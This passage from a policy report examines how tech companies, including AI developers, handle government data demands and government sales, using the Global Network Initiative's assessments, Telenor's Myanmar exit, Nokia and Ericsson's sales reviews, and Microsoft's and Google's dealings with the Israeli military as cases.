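The other part is a set of case studies, usually eight, which should show whether the company follows its procedures. The toolkit suggests that four concern specific government demands, with at least two about freedom of expression and two about privacy. It strongly recommends at least two more on due diligence, to show how its findings affected the company's decisions. Equipment vendors, which seldom receive demands themselves, can focus on how they check customers before a sale.

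The company may draft most of this, and the assessor then verifies it by asking questions and requesting evidence. Only the assessor may write certain parts, such as the comments on each case and the recommendations.

The GNI's civil society, academic and investor members can propose cases. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor has to list any proposal they turned down and explain why. This rule is probably the best protection against a company that wants to present only the eight cases that make it look best. However, the GNI weakens this protection by discouraging cases that the company can't describe in enough detail for a proper discussion. That makes the discussions better, but it will tend to exclude the most secret orders.

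A task force of GNI members then reads the report through a secure portal that prevents downloading and printing, and spends at least an hour questioning the company and the assessor. It votes on whether the company has made a "good faith effort" to apply the GNI's principles and has improved over time. The company under review doesn't vote. A favourable finding needs two-thirds of all the votes and at least half of those in each group of members. In the toolkit's voting form, companies hold six votes, NGOs three, academics two and investors one, so two of the three NGO members could block a favourable finding. The GNI's board makes the final decision.

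A company with a specific compliance problem has to draw up a plan to correct it. The board can also place a company under special review for 120 days, extend the review, and eventually end the company's membership.

These are real sanctions, but the standard is fairly easy to meet. It depends on effort and improvement, and it takes account of each company's size and business. The Global Network Initiative acknowledges that its board can't determine whether a company acted properly on each of the thousands of requests the company receives every year. Eight cases are a very small sample. The toolkit advises companies to avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" when they announce their results. This advice is sound, because a company can make an honest effort and still give the police the wrong person's data.

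### Has any company failed?

No company seems ever to have failed a GNI assessment, at least publicly. In the fourth round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases at eleven companies. The board found that all eleven were making good-faith efforts, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023).

The favourable findings may be deserved, because companies that volunteer for such scrutiny are probably better than average and have years to prepare. A company that expected to do badly could also stay out or leave. Vodafone's *Respecting human rights* refers to the company's "previous membership" of the GNI. But Vodafone was among the eleven that the board approved, and its departure may have had nothing to do with assessments. Whatever the reason, if every company gets the same favourable finding,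 users and investors can't use it to tell a careful company from a mediocre one.

Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Verizon, MTN, the Wikimedia Foundation, Google, Meta and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes what they did well and what some should improve. Verizon has a team of human rights lawyers and requires a specialised legal review of high-risk demands from abroad. Google has made its human rights council part of a more senior compliance body and enlarged its human rights team. Meta has formal routes for taking a problem as far as the chief executive, and it also has fixed thresholds that trigger further assessments.

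Zoom, MTN and Wikimedia were new to the process. Zoom was praised for handling government requests systematically and advised to set up a dedicated human rights function under senior direction. MTN, a telecoms company, had a practical handbook on digital rights and was advised to simplify it for local staff who aren't experts. Wikimedia, which relies heavily on its volunteer community to uphold the GNI's principles, was advised to write down standard procedures so that it would respond consistently to demands from different countries.

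This advice is useful, and an AI developer could adopt most of it quickly, but it mostly concerns how the companies organise themselves. A special review of high-risk demands protects users only if it sometimes leads the company to refuse a demand or get it narrowed.

The results also reach the public slowly. The Global Network Initiative published its report on the 2025 assessments in November 2026 and will publish the results of the 2026 assessments in 2027. In a fast-moving industry, a company may have changed its products and many of its customers by the time its results are published.

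### Orders that nobody may discuss

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped found the GNI but left in October 2013, after leaks revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2013) explained that companies could not talk about the secret orders they had received, so it would no longer sign joint statements that relied on what the companies told it about their security. It also doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses that governments had secretly created.

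The EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked the secrecy, and that the GNI had said its members wanted permission to disclose more. The EFF did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it gave initiatives like the GNI much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance since 2006. Many large companies had begun to publish reports on government demands, and GNI members were dealing faster with human rights cases on their own services.

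The Global Network Initiative requires assessors to report whether they had enough information, and companies to identify any limits on access as specifically as is practicable. This works when a company can admit that it is withholding something. But if an order forbids the company to reveal that the order exists, the assessor may sincerely report that access was sufficient. The NGO members can't propose the order as a case study either, because they don't know about it.

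The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has responded by arguing against the secrecy. Its *New Limits on US Government “Gag Orders”* (2017) welcomed Justice Department guidelines that let companies tell users sooner about some legally compelled searches, and called on Congress to put such measures into law. The GNI is right to target secrecy, since no assessor can overrule a court, but reducing it would help assessors only with the orders that governments agree to reveal.

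The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the GNI in 2016 for different reasons. Its directors thought that the GNI lacked staff, money and a shared vision. In their letter, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) called for "a credible and transparent system for evaluating company compliance". The GNI now cites the published toolkit as a concrete step towards transparency, and argues that companies are willing to discuss sensitive cases only because the discussions are confidential. Both arguments have some force. Outsiders can now read how an assessment works, but they still see little of what an assessor found at a particular company.

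### Can companies and their critics police companies?

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) objected more broadly to multi-stakeholder initiatives, bodies like the GNI in which companies and other groups set standards together. MSI Integrity was a research organisation that had studied these initiatives for a decade, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic says it examined 40 of them. According to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020), MSI Integrity concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". In its view, such initiatives could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust, but people should not rely on them to protect human rights, hold companies accountable or help victims obtain a remedy.

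This criticism applied to the whole class of schemes, and the GNI has some strengths that weaker ones might lack, such as the NGOs' power to deny a company a favourable finding. The criticism seems most justified on remedy. GNI case studies draw on company documents and interviews with the company's decision-makers, so a study could cover someone in Shi Tao's position without anybody asking what had happened to him.

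The Global Network Initiative views its own work much more favourably. When it published the fourth round of results, it wrote that users were benefiting from its members' work, and its chair, David Kaye, called the report part of "an important multistakeholder accountability mechanism". The GNI is hardly a neutral judge, but users probably have benefited, since a company that demands a signed order and reads it narrowly will hand over less than one that doesn't. MSI Integrity's distinction between learning and accountability fits the GNI fairly well, because the GNI's assessments give companies good advice but have not, as far as outsiders can tell, led to a penalty.

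### Telenor in Myanmar

The hardest known test of a GNI member came in Myanmar, where the army seized power on 1 February 2021. Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers there. In many ways it had been a model member. It published reports on government demands and pressed for legal limits on interception. Under its manual for handling demands, the riskiest ones went to a group of experts and the chief executive.

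Later that year, the Dutch research group SOMO complained about Telenor to Norway's National Contact Point on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar, whose names remain secret for their safety. The contact point hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies but can't order compensation. Most of what follows comes from its *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025).

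Official requests for historical customer data, which can include call records and locations but not the content of calls, rose from 9 in 2014 to 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021. Telenor met 86 per cent of them in 2019 and 94 per cent in 2020, and after the coup it met every request from the junta. A single request could cover several people. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reported that the junta received data on about 1,300 customers, of whom nearly 500 risked arrest as a result. Telenor did not dispute these numbers when the contact point invited it to comment. The contact point could not trace any particular arrest to the data, but thought it probable that the data could have helped the authorities identify and persecute people.

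The GNI's steps gave these customers very little protection. Insisting on domestic legal process was no use because the army could and did rewrite the law, and a court challenge was hardly realistic. On 14 February 2021, Telenor also stopped publishing the authorities' orders after learning that further disclosures could seriously endanger its employees.

The junta put heavy pressure on Telenor to activate equipment for intercepting communications in real time, but Telenor says it never did. It regarded activation as a red line, and Norwegian and EU sanctions would also have applied. But Telenor had already bought, installed and tested the equipment, and it has said it would probably have switched it on if its employees had been threatened.

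Telenor decided that it had to leave, and considered handing its licence back to the government, shutting the network down abruptly, or selling the business. It chose to sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. From November 2021, Telenor knew that the junta would probably require M1 to resell a majority of the shares to a local company. That company, Shwe Byain Phyu, was publicly known to have close ties to the junta. The sale went through on 25 March 2022, and the new owners received the customer records and the interception equipment.

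Telenor told the contact point that employees who deleted the records might have faced execution without trial, because the data centre was in an area under martial law. Deletion would also have taken a long time, and the army would probably have noticed before it was finished.

Telenor's broader defence was that the sale was a last resort. It expected the sale to keep hospitals, banks and millions of other customers connected, preserve its employees' jobs, and leave the country with a mobile operator independent of the military. That last hope ended when the junta insisted on a local majority owner. But Telenor was right that every option carried severe risks for customers and for its 734 employees in Myanmar, and its critics agreed in mediation.

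In December 2025, the Norwegian National Contact Point nevertheless found that Telenor's due diligence had not matched the severity and likelihood of the harms involved, and that the company had been wrong to systematically prioritize its own employees. Telenor had no exit strategy before the coup, and because it had not planned for a responsible exit when it entered the country or in the years that followed, it probably had fewer options at the end than it could have had. The human rights impact assessment it gave the contact point covered abandonment and insolvency, but not the sale it chose. As far as the contact point knew, the contract with M1 contained no specific human rights requirements.

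Telenor withheld its detailed risk assessments from the contact point for security reasons, and the contact point could not judge whether those reasons were valid. It noted that fuller information might have changed some of its conclusions.

Telenor could find some support for protecting its employees in the Global Network Initiative's guidelines, which say companies should implement the principles in a way that is consistent with "the safety and liberty of company personnel". The OECD's guidelines, however, follow the UN Guiding Principles, which rank harms by severity and give employees no automatic priority. Few people would ask a technician in Yangon to risk execution for a stranger's phone records. The criticism of Telenor's planning is much harder to answer, because in 2018 or 2019 the company could have worked out, without putting anyone in danger, how to leave and which records it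 needed to keep.

The GNI reached a more favourable conclusion about Telenor, one of the eleven companies its board approved in 2023. The Global Network Initiative's *Public Assessment Report* (2023) covers cases from October 2019 to October 2021, including the first eight months after the coup. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can try in good faith and still do too little. But the GNI's finding would have badly misled a customer in Yangon who took it as a sign that Telenor would protect her records.

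Timing further weakened the GNI's review. Its next round of assessments has a "gap period" from October 2021 to at least the end of March 2022, from which assessors take cases only by exception. Both the junta's demand for a local owner and the completion of the sale fell within that period.

Telenor and its critics have not settled what the company owes. The complainants proposed a fund for secure communications and emergency grants, and wanted Telenor to contribute $180 million, or $10 for each former customer. Telenor thought the fund's only purpose should be to raise awareness of digital risks among people in Myanmar. Sharing4Good's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* blames the failure of the mediation on Telenor's refusal to discuss its contribution, while Telenor says the complainants departed from the agreed process. The contact point recommended that Telenor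 help design a fund and pay into it. In October 2025, a group that included relatives of people who had died gave notice of a claim for compensation. They allege that the data Telenor shared led to arbitrary detention, torture and at least one execution.

An AI developer may be less exposed than Telenor was. According to a study that Telenor funded as part of the mediation, data is particularly sensitive when a company has offices, equipment or employees in the country, because the junta then has more power to demand it. A developer that serves the same users from abroad, with no local staff, can refuse an order without putting an employee in danger. If it opens an office there, or installs a model in a ministry's own data centre, it should decide beforehand what it would delete on leaving, who would have to delete it, and what the next owner could use.

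## Does selling to a government call for the same process?

Another company sold Telenor the interception equipment that Myanmar's junta later wanted switched on. That supplier presumably held no phone records and received no orders to hand them over. It could only decide whether to sell, what to leave out of the product and which conditions to put in the contract. An AI developer that sells to a ministry is in a similar position.

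The developer can reuse part of the GNI's procedure for government demands, mainly its insistence on a written purpose, a legal basis and a narrow scope. It needs other models for the rest. Nokia and Ericsson, two GNI members that make mobile network equipment, review their sales for possible misuse. In 2020 the US State Department also published a guide for American companies selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. Both precedents are useful, but Ericsson's figures suggest that such reviews place conditions on many sales and refuse very few.

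### What changes when the state is the buyer

Suppose a border police force wants to license a model to translate documents from asylum applicants. The developer can refuse more easily than a company that has received a lawful order, but it faces more commercial pressure to agree, because the contract may be an employee's sales target for the year, whereas answering a police order doesn't earn anyone a bonus.

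The asylum applicants are not the developer's users, so the developer may never see their names, and a woman who loses her case over a mistranslation has no account through which to complain. When the police demand data about a user, by contrast, the company usually knows whose account it is and can sometimes warn that person.

The force could also use the model for much more than translation. It could compare applicants' stories for inconsistencies, search the messages on seized phones, or list the lawyers who win the most appeals. None of this requires a new product, and the force might start doing it a year after signing the contract.

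The GNI's steps for a demand carry over to a sale unevenly:

| Step for a demand | Nearest equivalent in a sale |
|---|---|
| Get the order and its legal basis in writing | Get the intended use in writing, with the law that permits it |
| Get the name and signature of the official who authorised it | Have a named official answer for the use and request any new one |
| Read the order narrowly | License only the stated task, agency and sources of data |
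| Record every demand | Record every sale and approved use, though individual uses may stay hidden |
| Challenge a bad order in court | None before the sale, because the company can decline |
| Tell the user, where the law allows | None, because the company seldom knows who is affected |

A written purpose restricts a sale less than it appears to. An order for one account gives the police access to that account only, but a licence for "border management" lets them use almost everything the model can do. The developer would have to specify the task and the data, such as translating documents that applicants submit themselves, and make any other use a breach of contract.

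The question about legal basis has to change too. Almost any ministry can lawfully buy software, so the developer needs to know which law lets the force search a seized phone, and whether that law meets the three-part test.

A company selling to a government needs to decide whether the agency is fit to deal with, and to check what the agency does later. The procedure for government demands has no step for the first, because a company doesn't choose which agencies send it demands, and it has no step for the second either.

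### How Nokia and Ericsson review their sales

In their Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments, Nokia and Ericsson can focus on how they check customers before a sale. The GNI encourages this especially when the customer is a government, and also suggests case studies about the risks of their products. Vendors that run networks for customers can show how they carry out the requests those customers receive. An AI company that hosts a model for a defence contractor would be in a similar position.

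According to its document *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) does not dictate whether a member company enters or leaves a country, although an assessment may cover how the company decided. The GNI appears to leave decisions about individual sales to the company as well.

Nokia requires a human rights review as part of approving a sale. Staff answer a questionnaire about the country, the type of customer and the intended use, and a council of senior leaders can approve or deny the riskier deals. According to Nokia (2026), decisions rest on "human rights risk rather than commercial considerations".

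Nokia's web page *Human Rights* describes five of the company's reviews. In one, a government in a country that Nokia rated an extreme risk wanted a closed private network with an enhanced surveillance feature. Reviewers checked whether the network could connect to public ones and whether the government could use the feature for other purposes. Nokia approved the sale, limited its scope by contract and required a new review if anything material changed. In another, Nokia redesigned a product to separate a sensitive capability from the standard version, so that it could review a customer again before enabling that capability.

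Nokia also left one extreme-risk country after conditions deteriorated, winding down in phases and supporting its staff. But the other four examples don't include a sale that Nokia turned down, and the page doesn't name any countries or customers. An outsider can't tell whether Nokia should have approved the surveillance feature. The GNI recently gave the company a favourable finding, as it seems to have done for every company so far.

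Ericsson publishes figures on its reviews of proposed deals, in which specialists assess what personal data a product may process, what the customer wants the product for, who owns the customer, and how risky the country is. In 2025 they reviewed 1,244 cases, which covered about 22 per cent of the deals the company proposed to customers. They recommended no safeguards in 316 cases and some safeguards in 922, and advised against the other 6. From 2023 to 2025, according to Ericsson, they advised against 15 of 3,220 cases, or roughly one in 215.

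That doesn't prove the reviews are lax. Sales staff who know the rules may drop the worst deals before anyone reviews them, and a phone company that wants to extend its coverage rarely has bad intentions. But about three quarters of reviews end in a recommendation for safeguards, so the value of the process depends largely on whether those safeguards work, which the published figures don't show.

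Ericsson's figures also don't show how many of the six deals were abandoned. Ericsson used to label such cases "rejected" but, since revising the process, labels them "advised against". The sales organisation concerned decides whether to proceed, although a risk committee may review particularly sensitive cases. Nokia's arrangement looks better on this point because its council can deny a sale, but its 2025 account of the process doesn't give comparable figures. An AI developer should combine the two approaches, with a body outside the sales team that can refuse a sale and an annual count of how often it does.

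Ericsson's individual cases are more encouraging than its totals. One operator wanted a new network that would collect, correlate and store subscribers' data for the authorities. The reviewers recommended selling the network without those functions. A second operator wanted to connect Ericsson's equipment to another company's product for law enforcement access, and the reviewers recommended allowing access only with a valid warrant. They advised against a third deal, for public security communications, because the country was politically unstable and they saw no feasible way to reduce the risk.

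In all six cases that Ericsson describes, the direct customer was a telecoms operator, even where a defence body or the authorities would use the result. The precedent is slightly less close for an AI developer that sells directly to an army, because there is no operator in between that might ask for a warrant.

Checks at the point of sale also don't catch misuse by people who were never taught a system's limits. IHRB's *Digital Dangers*, a study of telecoms vendors, found that training an operator's staff to use systems correctly, including lawful interception systems, was critically important. The border force's officers would need to learn, for instance, that a fluent translation can be wrong.

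Nokia and Ericsson both have complaints channels open to outsiders, but almost nobody seems to use them to raise human rights concerns. Nokia received 884 reports in 2025 and classified none as concerning human rights. Ericsson received 1,153 and recorded none under human and labour rights, as in the two previous years. Ericsson estimates that its networks carry half of the world's 5G traffic outside China, so it would be surprising if no government had ever misused one. It is more likely that people under surveillance don't know whose equipment is involved.

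An AI developer can't copy the vendors' method exactly. In a phone network, the most dangerous functions, such as interception and the storage of subscribers' data, are often separate features that a vendor can leave out. A model, by contrast, summarises an asylum application and a dissident's diary with the same ability. The developer can withhold mostly what surrounds the model, such as connections to police databases, training on the agency's own files, or a version with weaker safeguards.

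Nokia's treatment of standard products would be risky for an AI developer to copy, for the same reason. Nokia allowed a sale of network equipment to an operator in an extreme-risk country after an initial screening, because the order included only standard functions. This makes some sense for a radio mast, but the standard version of a frontier model can already do most of what a secret police force would want from it. A developer that reviewed only special features would therefore miss most of the danger.

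An AI developer is better placed than Nokia in one respect, because it often runs the model on its own servers and can limit or end a customer's access, whereas Nokia rarely operates the networks it supplies.

### The State Department's guide

The State Department published its guide on 30 September 2020, after two years of work. According to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the guide covers products that a customer could use to monitor people or to collect and exploit their data, whether or not the seller intended or authorised this. The examples include data analytics. A general-purpose model fits this description because the border force could use it to search seized messages, even if the developer intended it only for translation.

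The seller first reviews the product, considering whether it can derive sensitive insights about identifiable people, whether it can do so without modification, and whether other suppliers offer the same thing. A frontier developer would have to answer yes to the first two. On the third, a developer that advertises its model as the best in the world can't easily argue that the police would get the same help elsewhere.

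Next, the seller reviews the buyer, focusing on the particular agency rather than the whole government. For the border force, the developer would look for evidence that officers had targeted journalists or minorities, find out how close the force was to the security services, and check whether independent judges supervised it. It could consult the American embassy and local human rights groups. Warning signs include an armed conflict in the region, vague surveillance laws, and indications that others besides the stated buyer will use the product. A seller that finds one of these signs should investigate further but doesn't have to abandon the deal.

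The recommended contract terms would suit an AI developer. Under them, the seller limits the permitted uses, restricts who may analyse and share the data, and reserves the right to end the contract if it finds evidence of misuse "in its sole discretion". Where feasible, it also provides the product through the cloud instead of installing it on the customer's premises, and issues licence keys that expire. A developer that hosts its own model gets much of this control with little extra effort.

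The State Department recommended that, after the sale, the seller repeat its review before renewing the licence or providing a new service, and when political changes make misuse more likely. If the seller receives a credible and significant complaint, it should disable the product remotely, or limit upgrades and support, until it finishes investigating. This is much stricter than the UN Guiding Principles. The State Department also recommended that companies report publicly on their due diligence, and on credible complaints, at least once a year. It acknowledged that not every recommendation would suit every sale.

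Most of these checks after the sale rely on somebody noticing the misuse. Journalists and local groups might discover that the border force was searching phones, but they are much less likely to learn what an intelligence agency does with a model on a classified network. A developer can do little with a right to end the contract on evidence of misuse if that evidence is secret.

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, criticized the draft in *Comments US State Department Draft Guidance Export Surveillance Technology* (2019). It objected that "surveillance" describes how someone uses a product more than the product itself. This is largely true, and even truer of a language model than of a camera, but it is a reason to examine the customer more closely, as the final guide emphasizes. ITIF also argued that many companies lack the means to judge whether a foreign agency is likely to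 abuse human rights. A start-up with twelve employees might well struggle to do this. A frontier developer can afford to hire people who know the country, so the objection is weaker in its case, though even they may learn little about a secretive agency.

The State Department's guide was voluntary. It urged companies to "consider whether to participate in" a transaction if they found that misuse was likely, according to the text excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). BIS, the US export-control agency, was still referring exporters to guidance on such transactions in its *Human Rights FAQs* (2023). It is less clear whether the State Department stands by the guide today. The guide also covers only foreign governments and private buyers close to them, so it gives an American developer no official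 advice about selling to the Pentagon or the FBI. The developer should probably still ask them the same questions.

### Guidance written for AI

More recent guidance explicitly covers AI but tends to be less specific about police and intelligence customers. The most relevant guidance for the GNI's members is the GNI's own brief of October 2025. The brief's discussion of procurement is partly about how governments shape the market by buying, and its examples of procurement in AI infrastructure are Chinese, Russian and Indian rules that favour local products. But the brief defines the deployment of AI to include unintended uses, even ones the developer has forbidden, so the border force's searches would fall within its scope.

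The annex to the brief gives more practical guidance on what a company should do when a government intervenes in an AI service. The company should assess whether the intervention is lawful, legitimate and necessary, interpret it narrowly, oppose it if it is disproportionate, and make sure that both sides document it. The GNI's principles don't clearly cover purchase orders, but the brief counts procurement as an intervention, so a developer could reasonably apply these steps to them.

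The annex has less detail on what happens after a sale. Where a company lacks operational control, the Global Network Initiative expects it to use its "best efforts" to manage risks with downstream partners and, where relevant, end users, starting with the most salient risks. It also asks companies to publish their impact assessments where possible. The annex has no item on selling to police forces, armies or intelligence services, and the notices it recommends would go to users of the AI service, so the asylum applicants would not receive one.

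The OECD's guidance for responsible AI deals with sales more directly, but the customers in its Company X example are an employer and a university, neither of which can classify its use of the product as secret. A developer could apply the same reasoning about a customer's record and stated purpose to the border force. It would also need a rule for customers that refuse to state their purpose, and the sensible rule is probably to decline the sale.

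The title of the UN Working Group's 2025 report refers to procurement and deployment, which suggests that the report approaches the problem from the buyer's side. A developer can still use that approach by asking a ministry what human rights assessment it carried out before buying. If the ministry has none, the developer has learned something about how the ministry will treat the contract's conditions. The UN human rights office addressed its 2026 warning about law enforcement to states, so the warning doesn't settle which police sales a developer should refuse.

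### What the law requires

Very little of this guidance is binding, although American export controls are. A company that needs an export licence may have to address human rights in its application, and BIS told exporters to put the relevant information in a letter of explanation. Many products need no licence, however, and Ropes & Gray thought the State Department's guide would be particularly helpful to companies selling them.

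The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 comes closer to making human rights due diligence compulsory, but it largely leaves out government customers. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers, and partners that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf, but not what customers do with those products. The UN human rights office had argued against this exclusion.

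The directive also exempts the distribution of weapons, and of controlled "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, once a government has authorised their export.

The directive will also apply to far fewer companies than the EU first planned. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. They also delayed its application until July 2029. A large American developer could well meet the threshold, but the directive wouldn't oblige it to find out how the border police were using its model.

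The EU's AI Act regulates some uses by the police, but it exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports depends more on what the customer intends. If an exporter learns through its own due diligence that a buyer outside the EU intends to use a cyber-surveillance product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. The rule applies to products specially designed for covert surveillance, which a general-purpose model probably isn't, and it doesn't apply when a company sells to its own government.

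## What have earlier reviews of government customers achieved?

The law rarely requires a company to find out what a government does with its products, so most companies that have investigated did so by choice or after embarrassing press coverage. Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud twice, and the second time it disabled some of the services the military was using. Google had a contract with the Israeli government vetted before signing and learned that it would see very little of what the government did with its products, but signed anyway. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, adopted a policy based on the UN Guiding Principles, but researchers continued to find its spyware on journalists' phones.

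All three companies had a human rights policy, but they found it much harder to see what the customer was doing. Google had also signed away most of its power to respond.

### Microsoft finds nothing

Microsoft, one of the GNI's founding companies, sells software, professional services, and Azure cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to the Israel Ministry of Defense. In January 2025 the Guardian and other outlets reported how much the Israeli military relied on Microsoft during the war in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to establish further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

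In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no sign that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It acknowledged that the review did not cover what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a separate government cloud that other companies supplied, because it could not see either. Microsoft nevertheless concluded that, as far as it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

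It also disclosed that it had given the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. It didn't say which requests it had denied, or why.

### The Guardian finds the phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published *‘A million calls an hour’*, an investigation with two Israeli outlets based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of calls that Palestinians made each day in Gaza and the West Bank.

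The project began in late 2021, when the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Microsoft then gave the unit a separate, customised area of Azure, and the system started running in 2022. It typically kept calls for about a month. Previously, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it regarded as suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, an officer who became interested in someone could listen to that person's calls from three weeks earlier.

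By July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Three sources from Unit 8200 said the system had helped to prepare airstrikes. Another said officers used it when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason.

Several sources also said that the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis. That may well be true, and preventing attacks is a legitimate aim under the three-part test. But the test also requires necessity and proportionality, and it is hard to see how recording a whole population, most of them not suspected of anything, could meet those requirements.

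Microsoft replied that it had not known what the unit was storing, and that Nadella had joined the meeting for ten minutes and heard nothing about the content of the data. According to the leaked record of the meeting, Nadella suggested that the unit start with certain workloads and gradually move towards putting 70 per cent of its data in the cloud. But Sariel appears to have mentioned only "sensitive workloads", not phone calls. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

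### Microsoft looks again

Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had not opened any of the customer's files and had worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails.

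Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off Unit 8200, which is fairly quick for a company dealing with part of an army, but the unit had already moved data out. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* described a hasty transfer of up to 8,000 terabytes from the Dutch data centre after the article appeared. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the military commented. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, noted that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability.

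The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but if they were right, Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance and did little to help the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

In June 2026, Microsoft published its final statement on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reported that Covington had finished its investigation and that its factual findings had not changed. The company promised to strengthen its human rights review before signing national security contracts and to look more closely at how it manages employees with security clearances in certain foreign countries. It also promised to re-examine its policies when a project or the political situation changes, give staff clearer guidance on when to escalate a problem, and let them report concerns anonymously through a new channel.

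The inquiry had consequences that the summary leaves out. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had gone on to examine other military units' use of Azure and that Microsoft had temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli office.

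The ministry is still a customer. According to Globes, its contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides want to continue on a smaller scale.

In May 2026 EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. A group of shareholders objected that the company's June summary leaves out whether the military used the recordings to choose targets, doesn't address remedy, and sets no deadlines for the promised changes. Their statement, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), supports a proposal for a report on whether Microsoft's due diligence works. A similar proposal won just over 26 per cent of the vote in 2025, and shareholders will vote on the new one on 8 December 2026.

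Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company owes a remedy only if it caused or contributed to the harm. Microsoft says it neither built the surveillance system nor advised on it. But the leaked documents describe its engineers in daily contact with the unit, designing security for the separate area of Azure to the unit's standards. That is more than renting out storage, and a company that takes the Principles seriously should at least explain whether it thinks it caused or contributed to the harm.

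### Why the May review missed it

Smith thanked the Guardian and said the newspaper had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. He was right, since a reviewer working for Microsoft was unlikely to get a Unit 8200 officer to describe how the unit planned airstrikes.

It is also only part of the explanation. Many of the Guardian's documents were Microsoft documents, and Covington found its evidence in Microsoft's records. The bills for storage in the Netherlands already existed in May. Whoever did the May review either didn't look at them or didn't see why they mattered.

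The earlier reviewers were probably asking the wrong question. They wanted to know whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, but a supplier's records rarely show this, because they don't show whether a customer used its stored data in an airstrike. The Guardian's article gave the later reviewers a specific unit, country and type of file to look for. Without those clues, even a diligent search of emails might have failed, because Microsoft had told its engineers not to mention Unit 8200 by name.

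The May review also relied heavily on interviews with employees, and some of those who knew most had reasons to keep quiet. Several people who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that senior people at Microsoft later worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. The inquiry looked at how employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and an army at war. One source told the Guardian that Microsoft's staff could easily have worked out what the data was, because the unit had said that it was out of space and that the files were audio.

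Some employees were apparently willing to talk to journalists, and Microsoft's anonymous channel is an attempt to hear from such people first. They may not trust it, because in 2025 the company fired four workers who had joined protests over Gaza. The shareholder group thinks the firings may deter others from reporting harm.

### Google is warned before it signs

Google's review of Project Nimbus was timely and identified the main problem. Under this 2021 contract, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google's cloud division wrote a confidential assessment about three months before the company won the contract. The Intercept later obtained the assessment and reported on it in *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google estimated that a cloud data centre for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2027,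 partly from private companies. It also warned that customers could use its services to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

Google hired BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, to vet its deal with the Israeli government. BSR recommended that Google withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google could have acted on this specific advice and still sold ordinary computing to the rest of the government.

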